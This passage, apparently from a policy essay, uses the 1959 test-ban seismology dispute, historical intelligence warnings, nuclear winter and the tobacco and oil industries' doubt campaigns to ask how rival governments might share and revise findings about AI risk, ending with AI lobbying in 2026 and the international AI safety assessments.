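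The most serious American argument, which did not depend on Hardtack II, was that a country could disguise a large test by exploding the bomb in an underground cavity. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the Geneva system. One of them, Albert Latter, calculated that an explosion in a large enough cavity would not crush the surrounding rock. The rock would spring back, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion.

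Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, had told the 1958 conference that such muffling would not work. He checked Latter's calculation, accepted it, and helped present it to the Soviet delegation in 1959, though he later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed" to suggest cheating on such a scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make almost no difference, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. After private meetings, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Later American experiments with chemical explosives confirmed that a cavity muffles the signal, but by a factor of less than 300. Digging the hole was also difficult. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of only 100 tons and had not begun to build it.

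The talks ended in December 1959 with an agreed list of possible technical improvements and three separate national reports.

### A partial ban, and better detection afterwards

Over the next three years the American estimates moved back toward the Soviet position. An explosion in New Mexico in 1961 produced a much stronger signal than expected. In 1962 American researchers cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. Washington had asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. It lowered its request to eight to ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

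The two governments never resolved that difference. In 1963 they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but they did not ban underground tests. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Seismologists solved much of the problem soon afterwards. They found that when an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake produces much larger waves along the surface. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress in 1959 that at least 100 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable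 from a five-kiloton test, but by the early 1970s the number was approximately zero.

Better forecasts of detection might not have produced a full ban in 1963. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved one, and the Soviet government disliked any inspection it could not control. But the pessimistic estimates gave opponents of a full ban a strong argument.

### Bent science or honest revision

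The scientists in the 1959 dispute seem to have been serving their governments. Barth found that their positions in the talks divided entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was wise. The Soviet scientists apparently could not sign anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. Romney's assumptions all made monitoring look too difficult. He overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both a network's ability to detect small events and the signal from a given explosion. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have been pessimistic one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of bias.

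There is better evidence that the Americans' original revision was honest. Eisenhower's science advisers, most of whom favoured a ban, approved the new analysis, although some later thought they had been too hasty. Bethe defended a theory that damaged his own cause. The Americans also published later findings that weakened their case for inspections. The British delegation broadly supported the American conclusions but disagreed about magnitudes and the number of earthquakes, so opinion did not split entirely along East-West lines. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

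Later measurements suggest that both formulas were about equally wrong. A formula published in 1981 for explosions at the Nevada test site gives a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between 3.65 and 4.2. The comparison is rough, because seismologists had changed how they measured magnitude. But it fits the simple explanation that the data from a few explosions allowed a wide range of answers and each delegation, without necessarily lying, settled on those that suited its government. Fisk said his team had been as "conservative as we could", and caution about detection happened to support the American demand for more controls.

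### The same mistake with a 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the administration was misreading the signals. Rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves more efficiently than rock under Nevada. By formulas that Richards and Zavales quote for the two sites, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which in Nevada would mean about 470 kilotons. The argument was about whether American officials had corrected enough for this difference.

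In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The two sides then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The measurements let both sides check their methods against the same explosions of known size, which they had been unable to do in 1959.

### Rules for revising findings about AI

Two governments that agreed on a finding about AI would probably have to revise it much sooner than they would like. Tsarapkin was right that new information can always appear, and a government that expects its rival to reopen every finding has little reason to accept one. But if neither government can reopen a finding, it will soon be wrong. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing, before they know which of them the next result will favour, on how to revise a finding.

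In March 1959, while the Soviet Union was still refusing to look at the Hardtack II data, the negotiators in Geneva agreed on a treaty article that required a review of the monitoring system after two years and allowed one every year after that. Two years would be too long for AI. A better rule might require a review every six months and let either side call an extra one if a new result moved an agreed estimate outside its stated range. That condition matters because the change in Rainier's estimated magnitude that helped reopen the 1958 report was less than half the original margin of error.

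The governments would also need to agree in advance on how to handle the data. If they were testing whether AI systems could carry out cyberattacks, then before anyone saw a score they could agree on the software, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the reasons for discarding a run. They should check that the Chinese and English texts describe the same test. As with jointly built warhead detectors, both sides could try the method first on something not secret, such as a published model.

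It is harder to decide how a treaty's limits should change when a finding changes. In 1960 the United States wanted the number of inspections to depend on the number of unexplained events, while the Soviet Union wanted a fixed number. Suppose an AI treaty let inspectors visit 20% of the data centres whose electricity use nobody could explain, and the governments expected 50 such sites a year, which would mean ten visits. If better satellite data revealed 500 unexplained sites, the same rule would allow 100 visits, and the inspected country might well suspect a trick. A fixed limit of ten would avoid this, but inspectors would see only 2% of the sites. The governments could compromise by letting the number of visits no more than double in any year, and by requiring both sides to reproduce the new result before the number rose further.

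The old limits should also stay in force during a review, so that neither side can escape them by producing new data or gain by refusing to look at it. It would help if whoever reported a problem also had to propose a remedy. The American panel's suggestions for improving the Geneva network might have been received better if Wadsworth had been able to present them alongside the bad news in January 1959.

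Rules like these would work less well if one government controlled most of the evidence. By 1959 only the United States had carried out underground nuclear tests, so only it could produce the data used to reopen the report. Soviet scientists could do little except criticise that data. American companies have a similar advantage with the most capable AI systems. Joint tests would reduce this advantage, as they did in 1988, but only if the companies gave Chinese scientists some access to those systems.

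Findings about AI are also harder to revise than findings in seismology. Earthquakes were much the same in 1969 as in 1959, so each new measurement helped to settle the old question. An AI system may be obsolete within months, and evaluators already disagree about how to measure the dangers of current ones. A finding about one generation of systems may therefore need an expiry date, after which the governments would have to test the next generation or fall back on a stricter limit they had already agreed on.

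## How governments have received unwelcome estimates and warnings

Governments often resist forecasts from their own intelligence services, even when no rival's scientists helped produce them. A leader who does nothing about a warning may disbelieve it, or may believe it and still think the drawbacks of acting are too great. A more trusted forecaster would mainly reduce disbelief.

### Stalin in 1941

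Stalin was surprised when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, despite many warnings. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, cites one count of 87 credible warnings that reached him in 1940 and 1941. Some were specific. On 17 June his security chief passed on a report from a source in the German air force staff, who said that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report that the source was a "disinformer". On 20 June a telegram from Sofia to Soviet military intelligence gave 21 or 22 June as a possible date, according to the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of declassified documents.

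Stalin had some grounds for doubt. He was sure that Hitler would deal with Britain before attacking the Soviet Union, and German deception encouraged this belief. Steury considers two letters from Hitler hard to dismiss, though some may question whether they are genuine. In them, Hitler wrote that his troops were in the east to escape British bombing and gave his word of honour that he would not attack. Churchill and Roosevelt also warned Stalin, but he had no particular reason to trust either. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, counts at least 14 specific invasion dates given in warnings that had already passed by 21 June. Some of those warnings may have been accurate when agents sent them, because Hitler had first planned to attack in May.

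Soviet officials also learned that honesty was dangerous. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered while suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin's views. Steury concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was to blame, which is hard to reconcile with Golikov's conduct.

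Stalin seems to have expected war with Germany eventually, but he doubted that it would come in 1941, and he wanted time to rebuild his army. He therefore avoided anything that might provoke Hitler, and even let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. Ignoring a true warning would lose him part of his army, but he thought that acting on a false one might start the war.

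### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2007, US intelligence agencies gave their government a different kind of unwelcome news when they concluded that the danger of Iran developing nuclear weapons was smaller than they had thought. In 2005 they had judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). A new estimate had reached much the same conclusion by June 2007, when new information arrived. Analysts spent months checking whether the information was Iranian disinformation, and the final version of the estimate had 1,500 source notes.

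*The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) describes how the estimate opened with a high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. The agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it, and moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option open. In a footnote, they defined "nuclear weapons program" as warhead design and secret uranium work, excluding the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared. But the administration was trying to stop the declared enrichment, because the supply of enriched uranium would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. The agencies had not changed their estimate of when Iran could have enough enriched uranium for one.

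The analysts had written the estimate on Iran for officials who already knew this background, and had decided not to publish it. President George W. Bush released the main findings anyway on 3 December, partly because he expected them to leak. He called the opening judgment "eye-popping" and wondered whether the analysts were so afraid of repeating their 2002 mistake over Iraq's weapons that they had underestimated Iran. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, defended the two officials responsible for the estimate, having spent several afternoons making them prove their case. Intelligence chiefs were still repeating the finding in early 2012.

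The estimate affected policy even though Bush doubted it. He reported that European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions faded, although the UN Security Council passed another round in March 2008. He later wrote that the estimate had also limited his military options. Israel was more cautious. JCFA's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), a commentary from a Jerusalem research centre, explained that Israel could not risk underestimating the threat and so planned for the worst case.

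A published forecast can therefore restrain a leader who does not accept it, as long as legislators and allies accept it. But Treverton faults the drafters for answering a narrow question when policymakers wanted to know how much to worry about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole. A shared AI forecast could similarly mislead governments if it opened with good news about one danger, such as AI-designed weapons, and they took that as a reason to relax about the others.

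### American warnings about Ukraine

In October 2021, US intelligence agencies told President Biden that Russia was planning a major attack on Ukraine. They had unusually detailed evidence of the plans but did not claim to know whether Vladimir Putin had decided to carry them out. Less than a week before the invasion of 24 February 2022, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had.

In mid-November the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed the ambassadors of all 30 NATO members. *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study (Jones, 2026), reports that the British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors agreed with the assessment. French and German officials doubted it, arguing that Russia had too few troops in place to occupy Ukraine. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that French military intelligence expected a conquest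 to have a "monstrous cost" and therefore thought Putin would choose another option. The French were right about the cost, but they wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh it as they did. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

The Americans' reputation made their warnings harder to believe. Their claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had been badly wrong, and The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered* mentions further mistrust after the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Americans also withheld some of their best evidence to protect their sources. An earlier Russian buildup had seemed to be a false alarm, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 and later sent most of them back to their bases, as The Intercept (2022) reported. The following winter, American and other officials suggested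 20 January and 16 February as possible dates for an attack, but none came on either day.

In Kyiv, disbelief in the warnings is hard to separate from concern about the harm that acting on them would do. President Zelensky thought the warnings were too vague, and that if the danger was urgent, the United States should already have sent more advanced weapons. People close to him thought Putin was bluffing. But Zelensky also feared that open preparations would cause a panic, and the invasion scare had an estimated economic cost of more than $15 billion. His military intelligence chief had publicly predicted in November that Russia would attack in January or February. Ukraine's military commander wanted to mobilise faster, but political obstacles held him back.

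Britain and the United States used the time to send weapons, including British anti-tank missiles, and to prepare sanctions. After about a month of briefings, the doubtful NATO members agreed to start planning for an invasion even though they still disagreed with the intelligence. This was a reasonable compromise, because planning is cheap. A government should act on a warning if

probability of attack > cost of acting / loss that acting would prevent.

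Suppose one government thinks an attack is 5% likely and another thinks it is 50% likely. Both then receive a warning that is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming than if it isn't. The first government's estimate should rise to about 17% and the second's to 80%. If planning costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 10%, so both governments should plan. If mobilising costs half of that loss, it is worthwhile only above 50%, so only the second should mobilise. Rival governments that disagree about the risk from AI could similarly agree on inexpensive precautions, such as an emergency hotline, long before they could agree on a halt.

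Researchers disagree about how well the American campaign worked. NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, considers it "decidedly successful" in convincing sceptical allies, while Gustafson and colleagues find that it had no immediate effect on them. The second view fits what Paris and Berlin believed before the invasion, though the briefings probably helped the allies respond quickly afterwards. Although the Americans predicted the attack correctly, they badly misjudged how Ukraine would fight, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

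### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other American scientists published calculations suggesting that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter". In their main scenario, a war would put 225 million tons of smoke into the atmosphere. Much of the northern hemisphere would lose more than 95% of its sunlight for over a week, and temperatures on land would stay below freezing for about three months. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the fierce debate that followed. The results depended heavily on how much smoke the fires would produce and how high it would rise, and by 1986 other American climate scientists expected a milder effect.

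Other American institutions took the warning seriously. According to an article on Portside, a study at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was in "qualitative accord" with it, though the study described cooling rather than freezing. News broadcasts collected by Retro Report show that a National Academy of Sciences panel broadly agreed in December 1984 and that the Pentagon accepted the idea in March 1985.

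Soviet scientists had announced similar results in 1983, and the press reported them as independent confirmation. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), an assessment by several US agencies, concluded that the Soviet work came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. Soviet scientists privately admitted to errors that made the effects look worse, but insisted in public that the effects were certain. This was a rival's judgement, but if it was right, the agreement between Soviet and American scientists added little evidence for nuclear winter.

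The Soviet government publicly treated nuclear winter as proven and used it to campaign against American weapons. The Reagan administration accepted that it was possible, but argued that it strengthened the case for existing US policies. The US Department of Defense's *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985) discussed nuclear winter alongside four of those policies: deterrence, new strategic weapons, missile defence and arms reductions.

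The CIA did not expect research on nuclear winter alone to change Soviet weapons programmes. Soviet leaders knew about the research, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had reportedly received a briefing on nuclear winter. But they were not yet convinced by the evidence and, more important in the CIA's view, they saw no sign that the United States was changing its own forces in response. If American leaders were also waiting for a Soviet response, each side's inaction would have given the other a reason not to act.

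The CIA also thought Soviet officials would be reluctant to accept a finding that undermined their strategy, which relied on massive early strikes that would produce a great deal of smoke. It expected them to demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. Even if convinced, they might respond with smaller and more accurate warheads, or put more emphasis on biological weapons.

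The CIA acknowledged that it did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. Three months later, Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He said in 2000 that the American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus for him to act, and in 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to cut military spending, and his later recollection is weak evidence of his motives. Still, his account suggests that the same finding can matter more to one leader than to his predecessor.

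### Why some warnings persuade

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is often reasonable to judge new reports by what one already believes, because most reports are ambiguous. In his study of the intelligence failure over Iraq, he thought that better analysis would have made American agencies less certain that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons, but would probably not have reversed their conclusion. Richard Betts, another political scientist, pointed out that agencies that raise the alarm more readily can miss fewer attacks but will raise more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive. Israel called up troops in May 1973 for an Egyptian attack that did not come, and was slow to call them up again before the real attack in October.

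Other researchers put more responsibility on the people giving the warning. Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat warning as a form of persuasion whose success depends partly on the political situation and on relations between the source and the recipient. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that earlier research put too much weight on leaders' lack of political will and did not clearly separate signs of trouble from actual warnings. Zelensky's complaint that American officials gave him too little detail supports this view, but Stalin's case does not, because several of his sources warned him very clearly.

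Famous failures are a poor guide to what makes warnings work. False alarms came before many surprise attacks, for example, but they may have been just as common before attacks that governments anticipated. Gustafson and colleagues note that studies of success are still rare. They draw on Erik Dahl's finding that warnings succeed when they are precise and policymakers are receptive.

The Battle of Midway in 1942 met both conditions. US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii believed that Japan was about to attack a place it called "AF", which they took to be Midway Island, but some officers in Washington disagreed. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. They soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his aircraft carriers to wait near the island, and their planes sank four Japanese carriers.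 The test helped settle the factual dispute within days. Nimitz could also act more easily than Stalin or Zelensky, because his country was already at war and he needed only to move his ships.

### Whether a better record or a joint source would have helped

In June 1941 Stalin ignored Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo who had reported that war with Germany was inevitable. That September Sorge reported that Japan would not attack the Soviet Union that year, and Stalin moved troops from the Far East to defend Moscow. By then events had proved Sorge right about Germany, which might have made Stalin more willing to believe him. But the new report was also welcome, other intelligence supported it, and some troops were already moving, so Sorge's better record may have made little difference. A joint Soviet-German assessment in June would probably have misled Stalin further, because Germany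 would have used its contribution to support Hitler's deception.

A better track record would probably have helped the Americans persuade their allies in 2021, because French and German officials remembered the faulty intelligence on Iraq. A jointly owned source might have helped less. Commercial satellite images already showed everyone the Russian troops, and the allies mostly disagreed about what Putin meant to do with them. Only Russia could have supplied better evidence of his intentions, and it was lying about them. In the Iranian case, international inspectors were already a source that no single government owned. They could report on declared enrichment, but not on whether Iran would decide to build a bomb.

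Nuclear winter was the best subject for joint research because the main uncertainties were physical and neither country gained by being wrong about them. American and Soviet scientists could have set test fires and measured the smoke together. The CIA thought the Soviet government would refuse because it had already declared nuclear winter proven and wanted its research to look independent. A joint study might have corrected the exaggerated Soviet results, but it would not have brought about the change in American forces that the CIA thought mattered more to Soviet leaders.

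## Organized campaigns to cast doubt on findings of risk

Stalin and Zelensky doubted the warnings they received for reasons of their own, but much of the public's doubt about smoking and climate change came from companies that paid to spread it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how these campaigns worked. Much of their evidence comes from papers that tobacco companies had to release because of lawsuits.

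### The methods of tobacco and oil companies

In December 1953, soon after researchers produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of several American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Within weeks they promised in more than 400 newspapers to fund research into smoking and health. As long as that research continued, they could say the question was still open. Much of the research was sound, but it often dealt with other causes of disease. From 1979 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research. One recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for work unrelated to smoking, on infectious proteins.

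The companies also demanded more certainty than science can usually give. An executive at Brown & Williamson, another tobacco company, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public had heard. Oil industry representatives drafted a plan in 1998 that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. Voters who have learned to ask for proof will want to wait, even when their government has good reason to act long before a warning is certain.

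Reporters often quoted one person from each side, which could make a few dissenters look like half a profession, because readers couldn't tell from the quotations whether experts were split 95 to 5 or 50 to 50. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied climate articles in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. They found that about 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that nature alone could explain the warming.

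Some campaigners attacked individual scientists. Benjamin Santer led the writing of the chapter behind the climate panel's 1995 finding of a "discernible" human influence on climate. After the Madrid meeting, he revised the chapter in response to comments. Seitz, who was not a climate scientist and had not been at the meeting, accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting the review process. The panel's leaders replied that Santer had followed the rules.

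Oreskes and Conway think Seitz acted less for money than from a fear, shared by a few other Cold War physicists, that environmental rules would lead to government control of the economy. A doubt campaign can therefore rely on people who believe what they say.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company Exxon publicly questioned climate models after its own scientists had produced good ones. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 16 temperature projections from seven internal memos and five published papers, dated 1977 to 2003. It compared them with later warming up to 2019 and with 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

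| | Exxon's projections | Independent projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score | 67% (72% for Exxon's own models) | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the projected warming | ± 21% | ± 16% |

A skill score of 100% means perfect agreement with observations, and a score below zero means a projection did worse than assuming no warming. Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the observed warming. Of the other six, four were too low and two too high. The company's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the climate panel announced in 1995 that it was.

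In 1988 an internal Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, called climate models "completely unproven". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew what difference it would make if carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million instead of 450. An Exxon projection from 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C.

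The accuracy of these projections is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem, because no executive in 1985 could have known how accurate they would prove. Exxon also let its scientists publish some of the work. It is more damaging that all of their projections ruled out zero human-caused warming, while the company kept saying publicly that science could not tell whether people were responsible.

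The researchers have interests too. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues had support from the Rockefeller Family Fund, among others. But they disclosed the legal work in the article, and anyone can compare Exxon's graphs with the temperature record.

### How to recognise organised doubt

Honest sceptics say much the same in private as in public and have little reason to hide who pays them. The tobacco companies said one thing in public and another in private, and they hid their funding of the campaign to cast doubt on the risks of smoking. British tobacco scientists who visited American companies and laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

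Neither hidden funding nor internal research that contradicts a company's public claims proves insincerity, because a hidden donor can pay for a true claim and a company's scientists can disagree with its managers. Proof also tends to come late. Journalists published Exxon's internal warnings in 2015, 38 years after the earliest of them. Governments negotiating over AI could not wait that long to learn who had been sincere.

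Scholars suggested as early as 2018 that people could use doubt about superintelligence for political ends, although much of the doubt then seemed to be part of an honest debate.

### Money and messages in the American AI debate

The AI industry now spends heavily on American politics, but much of this money is not used to dispute the risk. AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two opposing networks.

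One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reported that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given $40 million to the organisation behind it, Public First Action.

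The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

Koltai found that the networks' advertisements often do not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also varied their stance on Trump to suit the audience. Advertisements that don't mention AI may frighten or reward legislators, but they can't change what voters believe about its dangers.

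Secret payments to influencers are closer to the tobacco companies' methods. An investigation by the industry watchdog Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concluded in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles, some attacking "AI doomers" and others defending chip sales to China. Most of the posts disclosed no payment. The investigator inferred the payments from tracking links that led to one marketing company, which declined to comment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future.

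Build American AI also claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that the group spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to recruit them, though those supporters may well be sincere. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the group also paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said it had not known about the contractor's platform.

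Obsolete cites a marketing employee who said that another of the group's influencer campaigns aimed to present China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. Such a message can make restraint harder without casting doubt on any forecast, because it raises enmity. In the earlier two-state game with a 40% danger, increasing a state's enmity from 0.6 to 0.9 raises how confident it must be that its rival will show restraint from 64% to 73%.

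Opponents of AI rules have used the same rivalry in lobbying. In December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended a plan to override state AI laws by saying that those laws would let China "race ahead" (Lee 2025, *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*). Some of the lobbying has been misleading. In 2024, some venture capital firms spread a rumour that a California safety bill would send start-up founders to jail. An early version of the bill included penalties for lying to the state under oath, but not for failing to foresee a disaster.

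No public document seems to show an AI company or investor privately accepting a risk that it paid others to deny. Brockman's public positions are at least in tension. On 30 November 2026, he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, while he is also one of the main donors to a network that wants light regulation. But a national rulebook could include such limits, and he has not hidden his opinions or his donations.

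### Charges of self-interest on both sides

Sacks argues that AI companies' warnings are themselves a campaign. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

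Sacks repeated the charge after Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help build the next. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that large laboratories can absorb these fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem, but safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

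The charge concerns motives and costs, so it doesn't show whether the danger is real. DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, which were in fact destroying the ozone layer. It's hard to tell from Amodei's conduct what he hopes to gain. The rules he proposes would bind Anthropic, and he says the company recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. The delay is some evidence that he is sincere, although rules that slow everyone can also protect whoever is ahead.

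Sacks has faced similar suspicion because of his own AI investments (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025). Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use "regulatory capture" for the opposite danger, that large AI companies and governments are together weakening regulation. They found that the most common justifications for weakening it were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires a light touch.

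Other critics say that philanthropists have paid to promote alarm. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. It has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk, including research, advocacy and training for government posts. This money has probably brought the subject more attention in Washington. But the foundation publishes most of its grants, and nobody seems to have found evidence that it privately considers the risk small.

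Public First Action is less open, because the law does not require it to name its donors. It has passed about $24 million to super PACs. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. If that condition covered all of Anthropic's money, the $24 million came from donors voters may be unable to identify.

### Doubt in one country and agreement between two

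Tobacco executives publicly denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the leading AI companies describe the danger of theirs. In September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). VandeHei and Allen observed that there were still no new laws eleven weeks later. A company's warning about its own product may be easy to dismiss as salesmanship or an attempt to block competitors.

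Experts already disagree widely about the risk from AI, so a campaign to cast doubt would not have to invent a scientific dispute. Giving both sides equal space misled readers about climate change, but it may fairly reflect expert opinion on AI. The existing disagreement also makes it harder to tell paid doubt from sincere doubt.

A state could also spread doubt or alarm among its rival's public, as the Soviet government did with nuclear winter. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the company banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used its models in apparent covert attempts to influence the American debate on AI policy. OpenAI has its own stake in that debate. Chinese state media can also use American material openly. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cited reporting on Build American AI's influencers to argue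 that the United States exaggerates a Chinese AI threat.

Doubt in one country can prevent an agreement even if both governments accept the forecast. If Beijing sees a 40% chance that doubters will soon take power in Washington and resume the race, it can be at most 60% confident in American restraint. In the two-state game, Beijing needs 64% confidence to hold back when the danger is 40%, so it races. Washington expects this and races too.

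A campaign could block a treaty without persuading most Americans, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, 34 opponents are enough to block it. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it.

American voters, however, do not seem easy to reassure about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that super PACs favouring faster development struggled to turn their money into victories. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. But people who oppose a local data centre do not necessarily support a treaty with China.

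The Chinese government can suppress a public campaign to cast doubt on findings of risk, but Chinese companies can still dispute those findings with officials in private. American officials might not learn of these doubts until an agreement had begun to fail, whereas Chinese officials can read about American doubts in the newspapers.

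## What shared AI assessments have changed so far

By late 2026, governments could draw on two international assessments of AI. If such assessments lead rivals toward restraint, there should be some evidence of their influence in the talks that the United States and China held that year.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks, commissioned the first assessment and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the climate panel as the assessment's inspiration, but governments do not approve the text. According to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and the experts had full discretion over the content. About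 100 people contributed, including the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng.

The first full edition, published in January 2025, found that AI abilities were growing quickly and that experts disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of future systems. The second, published in February 2026, reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. TIME reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. By the second edition, the evidence of danger had grown, but the American government had also changed, as President Trump had taken office nine days before the first edition came out.

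### The UN panel and the American vote against it

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus in August 2025. The United States cast the only vote against a different resolution that day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, so it was evidently willing to oppose a resolution alone. But it didn't force a vote on the panel until February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 members.

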